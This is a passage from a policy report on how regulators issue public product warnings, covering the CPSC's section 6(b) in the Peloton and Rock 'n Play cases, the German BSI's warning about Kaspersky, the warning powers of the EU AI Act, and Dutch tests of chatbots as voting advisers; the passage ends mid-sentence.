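
### Accuracy against delay

The main argument for section 6(b) is that an agency can ruin a company with a mistaken warning. A small manufacturer with one product may fail before the agency retracts it. Mintz's *Consumer Product Safety Act, Section 6(b)* (2020), a law firm's defense of the provision, adds that companies report defects more readily if they don't fear a misleading disclosure.

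Consumer groups think the section's drawbacks are too great. Public Citizen's *Delay and Secrecy* (2019) argues that big companies use the section to delay safety information rather than correct it. The group's *Submitted Testimony on Infant Product Safety Protections* says that the threat of a lawsuit leads CPSC to issue vague warnings or none at all.

Section 6(b) also gives companies bargaining power. CPSC avoids a dispute if the company agrees to a joint announcement, so the company can trade its agreement for milder wording or a cheaper remedy. It may keep selling the product while they negotiate. A lawsuit is also a serious burden for a small agency. Arnold & Porter's *CPSC Notification Requirements, Recalls and Recent Enforcement Actions* (2026) puts CPSC's last full appropriation at about $151 million and the staffing level in its 2026 budget request at 459.

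Neither side has shown how often companies' objections catch a real error. Comparing the number of draft warnings that CPSC corrected after a company commented with the number it only delayed would do much to settle the argument.

### Peloton's Tread+

The Tread+ was a slatted-belt treadmill that sold for about $4,295. In March 2021 its maker, Peloton, disclosed that a child had died in an accident with one, and CPSC announced an investigation. CPSC also urged the company to recall the machine, according to Consumer Reports' *Urgent Safety Warning Issued for Peloton Tread+ Treadmill*.

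On 17 April, less than a month after announcing the investigation, CPSC warned the public without Peloton's agreement. CPSC's *Peloton Recalls Tread+ Treadmills After One Child Died* (2021) preserves the text of the warning, in which the agency used the urgency exception, stating that public health and safety required the notice. CPSC knew of 39 incidents, including the death. The warning described children trapped, pinned and pulled under the rear roller, and linked to a video of the hazard.

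The warning told people with small children or pets to stop using the treadmill. It advised anyone who had to keep using it to do so only in a locked room, unplug it afterward and store the safety key out of children's reach.

CPSC printed Peloton's reply in the same release, as section 6(b) requires. Peloton called the warning "inaccurate and misleading" and said the Tread+ was safe for people who followed the instructions, which told them to keep children, pets and objects away at all times. The company also said the machine met the applicable safety standards.

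CPSC and Peloton disagreed mainly about whether instructions were enough, and less about what had happened. CPSC believed that at least one incident had occurred while a parent was running, so locking the machine between workouts would not have prevented it. As Peloton said, keeping every child out of the room would have prevented it, but dozens of incidents suggest that households don't do that reliably. Both positions were printed together, so readers could judge the dispute for themselves. Printing the company's reply is probably the least burdensome protection in section 6(b), because it doesn't delay the warning.

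Peloton recalled the Tread+ on 5 May, 18 days after the warning. By then the company had received 72 reports of the machine pulling people, pets or objects underneath, including 29 of injuries to children. The warning had asked owners to report incidents, and some may have reported old ones, so the rise from 39 to 72 doesn't show that accidents continued at that rate.

The recall covered about 125,000 treadmills. Owners could get a full refund until November 2022, or keep the machine and have Peloton move it for free to a room that children couldn't enter. Peloton also added a software lock with a four-digit passcode. The company had resisted a recall before the warning and agreed to one soon after, so the warning probably sped up the recall. But Peloton was also under pressure from the investigation, and Consumer Reports had dropped the Tread+ from its ratings on 21 April.

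Peloton's shares fell by about 7% on the first trading day after the warning and by about 15% on the day of the recall. They had been falling since January, so a comparison over several months would overstate the treadmill's effect, but that decline can't explain one-day drops of this size. Publicity was only part of the reason for the larger drop. Refunding every owner would have cost more than $500 million, and Peloton told investors to expect about $165 million less revenue that quarter.

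In January 2023 Peloton agreed to pay a civil penalty of about $19 million. CPSC charged that the company began receiving reports of the hazard in December 2018 but did not notify the agency until March 2021, when it had more than 150. It also charged Peloton with distributing some treadmills after recalling them. The April warning mentioned only 39 incidents, so either the two figures count different things or the warning greatly understated the problem.

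The penalty was about twice the recent median of $9.3 million given in LexBlog's *Second Up to Bat at ICPHSO and Swinging Hard* (2026), but only about a ninth of the revenue that Peloton expected to lose in one quarter, so the recall cost the company more than the penalty did. The case also weakens the argument that section 6(b) encourages early reporting, because Peloton had the section's protection and, by CPSC's account, still waited more than two years to report. One case can't settle the question, since other companies may have reported sooner because of the section.

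### Inclined sleepers

Fisher-Price's Rock 'n Play held a baby at an angle on a padded seat. Parents used it for overnight sleep, despite longstanding advice to put babies to sleep flat on their backs. Fisher-Price sold 4.7 million in about ten years, according to CBS News' *Fisher-Price "ignored critical warnings" about infant sleeper*.

*Infant Deaths in Inclined Sleepers* (2021), a staff report by the House Committee on Oversight and Reform, examined what Fisher-Price and CPSC had known about the Rock 'n Play sleeper. WRKF (2021) reported that Fisher-Price's safety committee had raised concerns in 2008, before the product went on sale, and that the company had apparently consulted only one doctor, who was not a pediatrician. According to RTTNews' *Fisher-Price Ignored Safety Warnings on Rock 'n Play Sleeper*, Fisher-Price and CPSC knew of injuries and deaths as early as 2012, but CPSC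 first raised concerns with the company in 2018.

In May 2018 CPSC issued a general alert saying that babies had died after rolling over in inclined sleepers. It named no brand, so parents who owned a Rock 'n Play had to work out that the alert applied to it. On 5 April 2019 CPSC and Fisher-Price jointly named the product and reported ten deaths since 2015, but advised parents to stop using it only once a baby was three months old or could roll over. Three days later Consumer Reports linked it to at least 32 deaths, using data in which CPSC had mistakenly disclosed product names. Fisher-Price recalled every Rock 'n Play on 12 April.

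The public therefore waited about seven years to learn the product's name, and the recall came a week later. How much section 6(b) contributed to the wait is less clear than its critics suggest. No rule covered inclined sleepers in the way that rules covered cradles and bassinets, so CPSC could not use the exemption for products that violate a rule. It could have used the urgency exception, as it later did with Peloton, but didn't. The agency also did not raise the problem with the company for the first six years, which a duty to consult the manufacturer can't explain. Section 6(b) probably caused some of the delay in the last year. It may also have slowed recognition of the danger, because outside researchers couldn't see which products the reported deaths involved.

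The hazard was also harder to recognize than Peloton's, because a baby's death in a sleeper often has no clear cause, while a video can show a treadmill pulling a child underneath. In *Chairwoman Maloney Opening Statement*, Maloney told a House hearing that Mattel, which owns Fisher-Price, knew of deaths but claimed that its product was not the problem.

By January 2023, more than 90 deaths had been associated with the Rock 'n Play, according to CPSC's *Eight New Deaths in Rock ‘n Play as Tragedies Mount* (2023). Eight of those babies died after the recall, so more than 80 died before it, but CPSC knew of only a little over 30 at the time of the recall. Reports of deaths can arrive years late, so an agency that waits for a large number of them will wait too long.

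Those 80 or so deaths over about ten years on sale come to roughly eight a year. Each year of delay led to at most that many deaths, because some of the babies might have died in any bed and some parents would have ignored a warning. CPSC has been late with other products too. In 2024, six of its warnings concerned products already linked to 10 deaths and 31 injuries, according to Public Interest Network's *Safe at Home 2025* (2025).

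Congress banned inclined sleepers for infants in 2022 and gave manufacturers 180 days to comply, the House Committee on Oversight and Reform (2022) noted.

### How many owners respond

Few owners seem to act even on a recall. CPSC staff told a workshop in 2017 that companies had repaired, replaced or refunded only about 6% of the recalled products that had already reached consumers. That figure understates how many people stopped using a recalled product, because companies can't count someone who throws away a cheap toy without asking for a refund. It is still a poor result for expensive or long-lasting goods, which people are more likely to keep.

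CPSC blamed the eight later Rock 'n Play deaths partly on the terms of the recall, saying that Fisher-Price offered inadequate incentives and made it too hard to participate. Many owners could get only a voucher. Other remedies also take some effort. When a seller recalled a pressure washer in November 2026, owners had to cut the power cord in half and email the seller a photograph.

A public warning without a recall gives owners even less reason to act, because nobody refunds them. CPSC usually tells them to stop using the product and throw it away. In November 2026 it gave that advice to owners of about 210,000 HAIARA power banks after hundreds of reports of fires, explosions, burns and property damage (Phillips, 2026, *Own a HAIARA power bank?*). No published figure shows how many owners follow such advice, but the share is probably lower than for a recall that offers a refund.

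A warning also restricts sellers less than a recall does. Federal law bans the sale of a product once its maker has recalled it in consultation with CPSC, but a warning alone does not trigger that ban. *CPSC Is Tough on Chinese Factories* (2026), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, reports that Temu, a Chinese online marketplace, was still listing a drill six months after CPSC warned that it could explode and kill someone.

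### The surge in unilateral warnings

CPSC now often issues **unilateral warnings**, as it did with Peloton. It issues these without the company's agreement, usually after the company has refused a recall or not replied. CPSC issued three in 2020 and 64 in 2024, according to the Consumer Federation of America. (Public Interest Network counted 63 for 2024 and 38 for 2023.) In *An Analysis of Consumer Product Recalls in 2025*, Mays (2026) counted 422 recalls and calculated that there would have been 541 if every company named in a warning had agreed to one, which implies about 119 unilateral warnings that year.

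The pace seems to have held in 2026. CPSC's *Recalls & Product Safety Warnings* lists ten warnings in the three weekly batches from 29 October to 12 November, or about three a week, compared with a little over two a week in 2025. Three weeks are too few to establish a trend.

Most of the targets are unlike Peloton. Of the 64 warnings in 2024, 42 concerned products from China, 61 products sold online, and 43 products sold on Amazon. Product Safety Letter, a trade newsletter, listed three warnings from 5 March 2026, about power strips, heated insoles and dressers. Two of the sellers had refused a recall, and the Chinese maker of the insoles hadn't responded.

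Such sellers have little reputation to lose. One of the October 2026 warnings covered a single model of smoke and carbon monoxide alarm sold under three brand names, JuzhiAnn, Yfwsrecinoe and JAEHSKA. A seller can replace a name like that within a day, so a warning does little to deter it. These warnings work mainly by reaching owners and marketplaces. CPSC also sent more than 88,250 notices in 2025 asking online marketplaces to take down listings, which stops sales without the seller's cooperation.

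In January 2026, CPSC (2026) cited its record number of unilateral warnings as proof that section 6(b) is no "gag rule" and that the agency can warn the public without any change in the law. The number doesn't support so strong a claim, because in six of the ten warnings from late October and November 2026, CPSC said that the product violated a mandatory standard, and section 6(b) requires no advance notice for such warnings. A fairer test would be a legal product from a well-funded company that disputes the danger. The Peloton warning shows that CPSC can act quickly in such a case, but the Rock 'n Play shows that it might not.

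The section has not changed since 2008. Five days after the Peloton warning, members of Congress introduced a bill to repeal the section, the first such attempt in recent memory according to Crowell & Moring's *New Bills Seek to Repeal Controversial Provision of Product Safety Act* (2021). They tried again in March 2023. In 2014 and again in 2023, CPSC proposed revisions to the regulation that applies the section. It withdrew both proposals in August 2025, and the only reason it gave was that it had taken no action since the second, according to CPSC's *Disclosure of Interests in Commission Proceedings* (2025).

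The Toy Association has asked CPSC to follow due process before it issues unilateral notices, and in August 2026 the National Association of Manufacturers asked for a set procedure for determining whether a hazard exists, Product Safety Letter (2026) reported. Manufacturers have some grounds for concern, because in August 2025 the acting chairman, Peter Feldman, gained sole power over steps that usually need a majority of commissioners, and no new commissioner joined him for almost a year. During that time one person could apparently decide both that a product was dangerous and that its maker should get less than 15 days' notice. But a procedure that covered every warning would also slow down warnings about products that fail a mandatory test, where a mistake is least likely and the seller often doesn't answer.

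## The German warning against Kaspersky and the legal limits on warnings

In March 2022 Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) gave the Russian company Kaspersky three hours to object before advising the public to replace its antivirus software. Section 6(b) normally gives an American manufacturer at least 15 days to object before CPSC names its product. The BSI feared what the Russian state might do through Kaspersky, though it had found no flaw in the code. The case is therefore the closest precedent for warnings about AI products whose risk depends on who controls them, such as DeepSeek's chatbot.

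### A risk from the maker

Antivirus software needs deep access to a computer to find and remove malicious programs. It also keeps a permanent encrypted connection to its maker's servers, at least for updates, and users can't inspect the traffic. Anyone who controls the updates could therefore spy on users' computers or shut them down.

The BSI's warning, *Virenschutzsoftware des Herstellers Kaspersky* (2022), rated the risk of an attack as high and described three ways one could happen. Kaspersky could attack its customers on its own initiative, the Russian state could force it to, or someone could hack the company and use its software without its knowledge. The BSI also cited the war in Ukraine and Russia's recent threats against the EU, NATO and Germany.

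The BSI thought that government bodies and operators of critical infrastructure were among the most likely targets, and private users perhaps the least likely. It still advised everyone to switch to another product. It told companies to plan the change carefully, because a computer without protection is an easy target, and its FAQ summarized this as "Ablösen statt Abschalten" (replacing rather than switching off). The risk of substitution harm was low because consumers could turn on the protection built into their operating system, and nearly all the well-known antivirus programs worked reliably.

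On the day of the warning, Kaspersky (2022) replied that the BSI had acted on "political grounds" without a technical assessment of its products. It also pointed out that it had processed customers' data outside Russia since 2020. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2022) noted that this answered only part of the concern. Moving the data to Switzerland makes it harder for Russia to read, but the BSI also worried about the software on customers' own machines.

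The warning did not ban Kaspersky's products, which had about 10% of the German market, but company directors had strong reasons to follow it, since switching carried little legal risk and keeping the software might make them personally liable. Taylor Wessing explained that after an attack, directors might have to prove that they had acted with due care, and that courts could assume the BSI was neutral and competent. It advised companies that kept the software to document why. Insurers were apparently also looking into whether they could refuse to pay for Russian cyberattacks.

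Haar reports in *Ruling* that a Munich court rejected a customer's claim for damages because an official warning about possible espionage did not make Kaspersky's software defective.

### The court challenge

A German court can't annul a warning as it would an order, because a warning doesn't forbid anything. A company has to ask the court to make the authority retract it, according to a 2023 teaching case from the legal publisher Mohr Siebeck, which is modeled on the Kaspersky dispute. Kaspersky's German subsidiary applied for an urgent ruling on 21 March 2022. The administrative court in Cologne refused on 1 April, and the higher administrative court in Münster dismissed the appeal on 28 April.

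Kaspersky then complained to the Federal Constitutional Court (BVerfG), which rejected the complaint as inadmissible on 2 June. The decision, BVerfG's *Nichtannahmebeschluss* (2022), did not settle whether the warning was lawful. The lower courts had made only the summary check usual in urgent cases, and the answer depended partly on facts about the software's security that no court had yet examined, so Kaspersky had to bring full proceedings first. The company later said the Constitutional Court had found the warning's legality unclear, which slightly overstates the decision. The court said only that the main case had not been decided and was not obviously hopeless.

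Kaspersky also failed to show that waiting for a full trial would do it irreparable harm. The revenue losses it reported differed considerably from those it had given the lower courts for the same date, and it supplied no newer figures. Russia had invaded Ukraine only 19 days before the warning. Kaspersky said the war had reduced its sales in that time but that marketing had made up for this. With the two events so close together, it would be hard to separate their effects even with good monthly sales figures.

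### What a German court asks

German authorities can inform the public about their work without special permission, but they need a basis in statute if they name a company and harm its business. In *Behörde darf bei Bussgeldverfahren betroffene Firmen nicht namentlich erwähnen*, the lawyer Bahr (2022) describes a 2021 case in which the Federal Network Agency, which regulates telecoms, broke this rule. It had fined a telemarketing company for unwanted calls and named it in a press release. The Münster court found that the law allowed the agency to avert a specific danger. That might have justified a warning about future calls if the agency had solid evidence that they were coming, but the fine did not count as such evidence. The court also ruled out general deterrence as a reason to publish. By that standard, a German agency would need explicit authorization from parliament to issue press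 releases about fines as OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator, does.

The BSI did have a statute, Section 7 of the BSI Act, that allowed it to warn about security gaps in IT products, malicious software, and data loss or unauthorized access to data. None of these obviously describes a company that its government might coerce, and a week after the warning the law firm Taylor Wessing found it unclear which clause applied. The Cologne court relied on the clause about security gaps. It reasoned that antivirus software has all the features of a security gap because of its deep access to a computer, and that people use it only because they trust its maker. In the court's view, if they can no longer trust the maker, the software counts as a security gap.

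On this reading, a program can become a security gap without any change to its code. That fits how antivirus software works, but gives the BSI wide discretion, because the agency has to judge a company's political situation. Kaspersky is lobbying to limit warnings to flaws that a software update can fix, according to its entry in the German parliament's lobbying register (Lobbyregister, *Konkretisierung der Rolle des BSI sowie der Warnbefugnis des BSI*, 2024). Such a limit would protect companies from warnings based on speculation about their governments, but it would also rule out a warning like the one the BSI gave, even if the danger were real.

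Bahr notes that most other German authorities have no similar power, and he singles out data protection law. A German data protection authority that named an AI company could therefore lose in court even if everything it published were true.

The Münster court required the BSI to report facts correctly and to base its judgments on a factual core that was accurate or at least reasonable. An authority can warn before it has settled the facts, but only if it has investigated as carefully as the circumstances allow and the public has an important interest in knowing. It should then tell people what is still uncertain. These rules go back to a 2002 Constitutional Court ruling on a government list of wines that contained diethylene glycol, an industrial chemical.

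The BSI warned that Russia could misuse Kaspersky's software but did not claim that it had. Hamburg's officials, by contrast, had told the public that Spanish cucumbers were a source of an epidemic before a test could confirm it. According to B2B Cyber Security's *Kaspersky vs. BSI*, the Münster court accepted that the BSI had "sufficient indications" of a risk because of the actions of Russia's military and intelligence services and Russia's threats against Germany. The court relied on the BSI's assessment of the general threat and did not require proof that Kaspersky had done anything wrong.

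**Is the warning proportionate?** The court thought the warning was a suitable and necessary way to reduce the risk of attack. It also found that the BSI had shown restraint by recommending a replacement only after each user had assessed their own risk, according to a translation of its press release in the blog post *OLG court ruling*. But the BSI thought private users were probably the least at risk, so it could have taken the milder step of advising only government bodies, critical infrastructure and large companies, much as the FDA limited its pepper advice to people who were especially vulnerable. The argument against a narrower warning is that attackers can use a hijacked home computer to reach other targets, and that telling hospitals but not families to drop the product would have left families to assume it was safe.

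The BSI's *Warnings concerning vulnerabilities in information technology products and services* describes its normal practice, which is to contact the manufacturer in good time and set a reasonable deadline unless delay would be dangerous. On 14 March, the BSI emailed Kaspersky at two group mailboxes and asked for an answer within three hours. Kaspersky missed the deadline, and the BSI published its warning the next day.

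Eugene Kaspersky, the company's founder, complained in an open letter that the company had been given "mere hours" to respond. The BSI had started discussing the problem about a week after the invasion and had already spent more than a week on the warning, so it could probably have waited one more day for an answer. Under the Münster court's test, however, an authority hears the company where appropriate, as a way of getting the facts right. This protects companies less than section 6(b), which gives them a right to notice and lets them have their comments printed beside the warning. Printing Kaspersky's reply would have taken the BSI almost no time, and readers would have learned that the company processed customer data outside Russia, which the BSI did not mention.

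### Whether the decision was political

The broadcaster Bayerischer Rundfunk and the magazine *Der Spiegel* used a freedom of information request to get about 370 pages of the BSI's files. B2B Cyber Security's *Research* reports their findings that the interior ministry, which supervises the BSI, was heavily involved and that political considerations played an important part. The reporters showed the documents to Dennis-Kenji Kipker, a professor of IT security law in Bremen, who concluded that the BSI had "clearly" worked backward from the result it wanted. The BSI Act requires the office to work from scientific and technical findings.

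According to the blog post *Some insights about the warning of German BSI against Kaspersky antivirus software*, Kaspersky had emailed the BSI to ask for its backing because customers were asking whether the products were still safe to use. The BSI's president, Arne Schönbohm, told his staff not to respond. The post describes the three-hour deadline as clumsy but defends the warning with the question of how people would have reacted if the BSI had stayed silent and an attack had followed.

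The Münster court had already found in April that the warning was neither politically motivated nor merely symbolic. The files make that finding harder to accept in full, but "political" covers two different complaints. One is that the BSI considered whether Moscow might coerce a Russian company. That is a political question, but it is also a legitimate security question, and the BSI could not have assessed the risk without it. The other complaint is that the BSI warned to please the ministry or make a gesture against Russia. That would have been improper, but heise online's *Kaspersky*, a 2026 news report, notes that nobody has substantiated the suspicion. Kipker's criticism of the order of the reasoning is more persuasive, because an office that has already decided to warn has little reason to look for evidence against the warning. Kaspersky says that the BSI never took up its offers of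 tests and audits.

Critics also asked why the BSI had singled out one company. Kipker would have preferred a general alert about Russian products. But antivirus software has much deeper access to a computer than most programs do, so a general alert would have harmed many companies whose products posed less risk. If the alert had covered only Russian antivirus software, readers would have known it meant Kaspersky anyway.

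Members of parliament asked why the BSI had not warned about Protelion, a security company with Russian ties. The government told the Bundestag that there had been no reason for a deeper investigation and that the BSI knew of no plans to use the product in the federal administration. It makes sense to start with the more widely used product. But the answer also means that the BSI's choice of which companies to name depends partly on how much it expects their products to be used, and the Kaspersky warning did not mention this.

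### When a warning has to end

Under its published procedure, the BSI archives a warning after one month if the manufacturer takes suitable action and after six months if it doesn't. Archiving does not cancel the warning, and the BSI never issues an all-clear, because users who haven't installed a fix are still at risk. This works for an ordinary software flaw, but Kaspersky had no flaw to fix. The BSI's website therefore lists the warning as archived while the BSI says it still applies, and a user who finds it there can't easily tell whether it does.

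German law has become stricter about old warnings. In 2018 the Constitutional Court ruled that a law requiring officials to publish food businesses' violations was disproportionate because it set no time limit. A revised BSI Act took effect on 6 December 2025 (SZA, *Aktuelle Entwicklungen im Bereich Cybersicherheit*, 2026). Its section 13 requires the BSI to remove a warning six months after publication unless there are still sufficient indications of a danger to IT security. The BSI therefore has to justify keeping a warning, without the company having to prove that it is safe.

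Two days after the law took effect, the BSI's leadership discussed the Kaspersky warning. Kaspersky obtained the minutes, and Michels, its European public affairs director, quotes them in letters to the BSI and to parliament (*Kaspersky-Warnung*). One department head argued that the BSI should keep the warning because the facts hadn't changed and withdrawing it would raise doubts for no reason. The vice-president agreed. Michels also claims that the department responsible for the warning had proposed removing it and that the BSI's lawyers had pointed to the risk of a lawsuit. Kaspersky's side selected this material from the files, so it may leave out the BSI's better arguments.

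The point about unchanged facts is reasonable, since Russia was still at war with Ukraine. The worry about raising doubts is not, because it concerns the BSI's reputation rather than whether the software is dangerous.

Michels argues that nearly four years without an incident show that the BSI misjudged the risk. He also cites an outside audit of how Kaspersky developed and released its antivirus updates from August 2024 to July 2025. He adds that Spain's national cryptology center approved some Kaspersky products at a high security level. The audit is relevant because the BSI was worried about an attack through updates. The years without an incident are weaker evidence, since a state that could attack through antivirus software might save that ability for a serious conflict.

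But if neither audits nor a clean record can count in Kaspersky's favor, nothing the company does in Russia will end the warning, and the six-month rule has little effect. The BSI could avoid this by stating what would lead it to withdraw the warning, such as Kaspersky moving the staff and systems that control updates out of the Russian state's reach.

On 15 January 2026 Kaspersky demanded that the BSI remove the warning, and later set a deadline of 29 January. The BSI kept the warning and told heise online that its reasons had not changed. Members of parliament from the governing CDU and the opposition Greens showed little sympathy for the company. Four years after the warning, the Cologne court knew of no full proceedings, though Kaspersky says it reserves the right to sue. It estimates the damage to itself and its partners in the high hundreds of millions of euros. No court has tested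 that figure, and American sanctions have also hurt the company. Michels claims that some companies suffered ransomware attacks after switching away from Kaspersky, but this doesn't show that the warning weakened security, because he gives no attack rate for the companies that kept using it.

Bavaria has a clearer rule for warnings that turn out to be wrong. Under Article 47 of its digital law (Gesetze Bayern, *BayDiG*), the state's IT security office must promptly announce that information was false if the affected company asks, and should do so in the same way it published the original. This rule would not have helped Kaspersky, because the BSI's warning was a forecast of a kind that nobody can prove false.

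The BSI is also getting stronger powers. In October 2026 the Bundestag passed a law to apply the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security rules for digital products, and the BSI will be able to have unsafe products taken off the market (Löw 2026, *CRA-Gesetz*). A company can challenge a formal order more directly than a warning, so it may have better legal protection against the harsher measure. The American tomato growers, for example, could not claim compensation because the FDA had banned nothing.

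### The United States, EU food law and Australia

American courts rarely reach the questions that the Münster court asked. For *Adverse Publicity by Administrative Agencies* (1973), the law professor Gellhorn interviewed officials and companies hurt by bad publicity. He found that agencies could ruin a company without following any standard or safeguard. One example was Bon Vivant, a soup maker ruined after the FDA announced that some of its cans contained botulin. He thought that publicity does more harm when the public disapproves strongly, when the company depends on its reputation, when the damage spreads beyond the offending conduct, and when the news is likely to reach people.

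Gellhorn also showed that the way officials announce a warning can mislead people even when the warning is right. The US government's 1964 report on smoking only reviewed existing studies. Officials prepared it in great secrecy, released it on a Saturday to get into the Sunday papers, and kept reporters in the room until the news conference. Much of the press presented it as new proof, and cigarette sales slumped. Officials had disclosed the report's limits in the text, but few people noticed them.

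Gellhorn's work was the basis for ACUS's Recommendation 73-1, which urged agencies to write their own rules on publicity. He had also considered stronger controls, including direct court review and a broader right to sue the government for damages. Seaside Farm later lost a damages claim of this kind over tomatoes.

Cortez (2011), in *Adverse Publicity by Administrative Agencies in the Internet Era*, found that since 1973 the FDA and the Federal Trade Commission had adopted standards for publicity, but most agencies had not, and neither Congress nor the courts had imposed any. He examined more than two dozen lawsuits and found judges reluctant to review publicity, because American courts generally review only "final agency action" and tend to see a press release as an intermediate step. He argued that Congress should let courts review publicity used as a punishment, and that it should give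 agencies stronger formal powers so that they would depend on publicity less. He also noted that over the same period social media had made official messages shorter and easier to misread, and stock markets had begun to react to them faster.

In a later case, three doctors sued over the FDA's campaign against taking ivermectin, a drug for parasites, as a treatment for Covid-19. One FDA post read, "You are not a horse. You are not a cow. Seriously, y'all. Stop it." In *Apter v. Department of Health and Human Services* (2023), a federal appeal court held that the FDA has authority to inform people but not to "endorse, denounce, or advise". The court allowed the lawsuit to continue without deciding the whole case, and in 2024 the FDA settled by agreeing to remove the posts, without admitting wrongdoing.

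The line between informing and advising is hard to apply, because a useful warning usually tells people what to do. Under the *Apter* reasoning, an agency could describe how antivirus updates might be misused, but it would need clear authority from Congress to recommend replacing a particular brand. In Bavaria, the power to warn about IT security expressly includes recommending security measures, which avoids the problem. American agencies should therefore check their own statutes for similar wording before they publish advice about AI products.

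Article 10 of the EU's 2002 general food law regulation requires authorities to inform the public when they have reasonable grounds to suspect that a food may endanger health, so an authority that waits for proof may be breaking the law. Authorities must identify the food as fully as possible, describe the risk, and say what they are doing about it. The steps they take should depend on how serious the risk is. The article does not require a hearing for the producer, so any right to one has to come from national law. In *Berger* (2013), a case about a Bavarian game meat company, the EU's Court of Justice held that the article does not prevent national laws from letting officials name the producer of food that is unfit to eat but not harmful.

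Under section 223 of the Australian Consumer Law, a regulator can issue a public warning only if it has reasonable grounds to suspect that conduct may break certain provisions of that law. It must also be satisfied that people have suffered or are likely to suffer detriment, and that a warning is in the public interest. A company can check a published notice against each condition. This power would not have covered a case like Kaspersky's, because the BSI did not suspect a breach of the law. A separate power lets a minister warn about possible risks from consumer goods or announce that they are under investigation. If the investigation ends without a ban or recall, the minister must publish the results, so a company under suspicion does not have to wait indefinitely for an answer.

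### Public warnings under the EU AI Act

Article 74 of the EU AI Act applies the EU's 2019 market surveillance regulation, which covers many kinds of product, to AI systems. Most of the powers to inform the public are in the 2019 regulation:

- **Article 16** allows a national authority to require a company to alert users at risk, including through special warnings. If the company fails to act or the risk persists, the authority must have the product restricted, withdrawn or recalled, and must make sure that the public is told.
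- **Article 17** requires authorities to publish any information they consider relevant to protecting users, while respecting trade secrets.
- **Article 18** gives the company at least ten working days to respond before an authority takes a measure. An authority can skip this step in an urgent case, but must then hear the company as soon as possible afterward.

Article 79 of the AI Act extends these powers to AI systems that endanger health, safety or fundamental rights. If an authority finds that such a system breaks the Act's rules, it gives the company at most 15 working days to fix, withdraw or recall it. Article 82 lets the authority demand changes to high-risk systems that are dangerous even though they follow the rules.

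Article 17 comes closest to a power to issue a plain public warning. It is broad, and it leaves open whether publishing information counts as a "measure" that entitles the company to its ten days. A company would argue that it does, because a named warning can harm it more than a formal order. An authority could reply that a statement without legal force is not such a measure, and German courts might agree. The authority could avoid the dispute by giving the company the ten days whenever the danger allows.

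The market surveillance regulation has applied in full since 16 July 2021, and the AI Act's enforcement chapter since 2 August 2026. But the EU has postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, *Regulating AI Agents*, 2026). Most of the Act's substantive duties apply only to these systems, so until then an authority has few breaches to cite. The clearest are practices that the Act has banned since February 2025, such as manipulating people in ways likely to cause them significant harm.

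If the same company makes a general-purpose model and the chatbot built on it, the European Commission's AI Office has the powers of a market surveillance authority over the chatbot. For the model, Article 93 allows the Commission to ask the company to reduce a serious risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, but it does not mention warning users. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that AI agents, which act on their own across many tasks, make it harder to tell whether the AI Office or a national authority is responsible, and that this could delay a response. This uncertainty could also delay a warning.

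## Dutch warnings about chatbots as voting advisers

The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), tested chatbots before warning voters about them. On 21 October 2025, eight days before a national election, it told voters not to rely on chatbots for advice on which party to choose. On 12 March 2026, six days before municipal elections, it warned that chatbots ignore local parties, according to NL Times' *voting aid*.

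AP ran these tests as the Netherlands' coordinating supervisor of AI and algorithms, according to a briefing for the interior minister (Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties, *Beantwoording Kamervragen Bikker (ChristenUnie) over het bericht dat AI-gegenereerde stemhulpen kiezers misleiden*, 2026). No Dutch authority had the power to stop a chatbot from giving unreliable voting advice, so AP could not have issued an order instead of a warning.

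### The October test

AP used two established Dutch voting aids, StemWijzer and Kieskompas, to build profiles of typical voters, according to Firstpost's *Don’t let AI chatbots tell you how to vote, Dutch watchdog warns*. Users of these aids answer about 30 questions and see which parties' positions are closest to their answers. AP made 200 profiles for each party in parliament and gave them to ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Mistral's Le Chat, as Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien (2025) reported in *Fact check* for Euronews.

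Al Jazeera's *Don't ask AI for advice on how to vote, Dutch watchdog warns* (2025) reports that AP asked the chatbots for the three parties that best matched each profile. It gives a total of 1,500 profiles, but 200 for each of 15 parties would make 3,000. Both numbers could be right if each voting aid supplied 100 profiles per party, though that is a guess.

In more than 56% of cases, a chatbot's first choice was either the PVV, Geert Wilders's far-right party, or GroenLinks-PvdA, an alliance of greens and social democrats, and for one chatbot the figure was over 80%. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *AP warns* (2025) also reports that four parties, including the Christian Democrats (CDA) and the farmers' party BBB, almost never came first, even when a profile matched their views exactly. The PVV came first in about 30% of cases and GroenLinks-PvdA in about 25%, according to Dutch News'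 *Chatbots make “unreliable” voting aids, privacy watchdog warns* (2025).

### How bad is 56%?

GMA Network's *Dutch watchdog warns voters against using AI chatbots ahead of election*, a Reuters story, compared the 56% with opinion polls, which had the two parties at 20% and 16%. This comparison understates how much the chatbots favoured the two parties, because AP had made the same number of profiles for every party, large or small. A chatbot that matched every profile correctly would have put the two parties first in only 2 of 15 cases, or about 13%.

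The polls can still help test whether the chatbots were failing to tell similar parties apart and guessing according to popularity. A chatbot that ignored the profiles and picked parties in proportion to their poll ratings would have named the two parties in about 36% of cases, and the actual figure was 20 points higher.

Suppose the chatbots got every PVV and GroenLinks-PvdA profile right. The rest of the 56% must then have come from profiles of the other 13 parties:

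$$\frac{56\% - 13.3\%}{100\% - 13.3\%} \approx 49\%$$

So the chatbots recommended one of the two parties first to at least about half of the other parties' typical voters. Real voters are not spread evenly across parties, and in the polls 64% preferred one of the others. If their questions resembled AP's profiles, the chatbots would have recommended one of the two first to about 31% of voters who asked (64% × 49%), even though another party suited them better. That is lower than the test's headline figure, but still far too high for a voting aid.

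International IDEA, an intergovernmental organization that supports democracy, noted in its account of the election that AP did not accuse the companies of doing this on purpose. Joost van der Burgt, AP's project manager, told Euronews that chatbots are statistical machines. Given a left-wing or right-wing profile, they pick a party on that side that looks like a safe choice. This explains reasonably well why they often recommended the two big parties, but not why they also recommended JA21 surprisingly often, since JA21 is a young right-wing party with relatively little media coverage.

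### Testing a product that keeps changing

A chatbot generates answers by sampling likely words, so the same question can produce a different answer a minute later. It may also search the web or use stored information about the user, and the company can replace the underlying model at any time. Asking a question once therefore shows only how one version answered that day.

AP's main result was that the chatbots' answers were concentrated on two parties. Random variation does not explain this well, because random answers would have been spread over 15 parties.

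Wording is a more serious problem, because a badly phrased question can push every answer in the same direction, and adding profiles doesn't help. If a tester uses *m* different wordings and *n* profiles, the error in the measured share *p* is roughly

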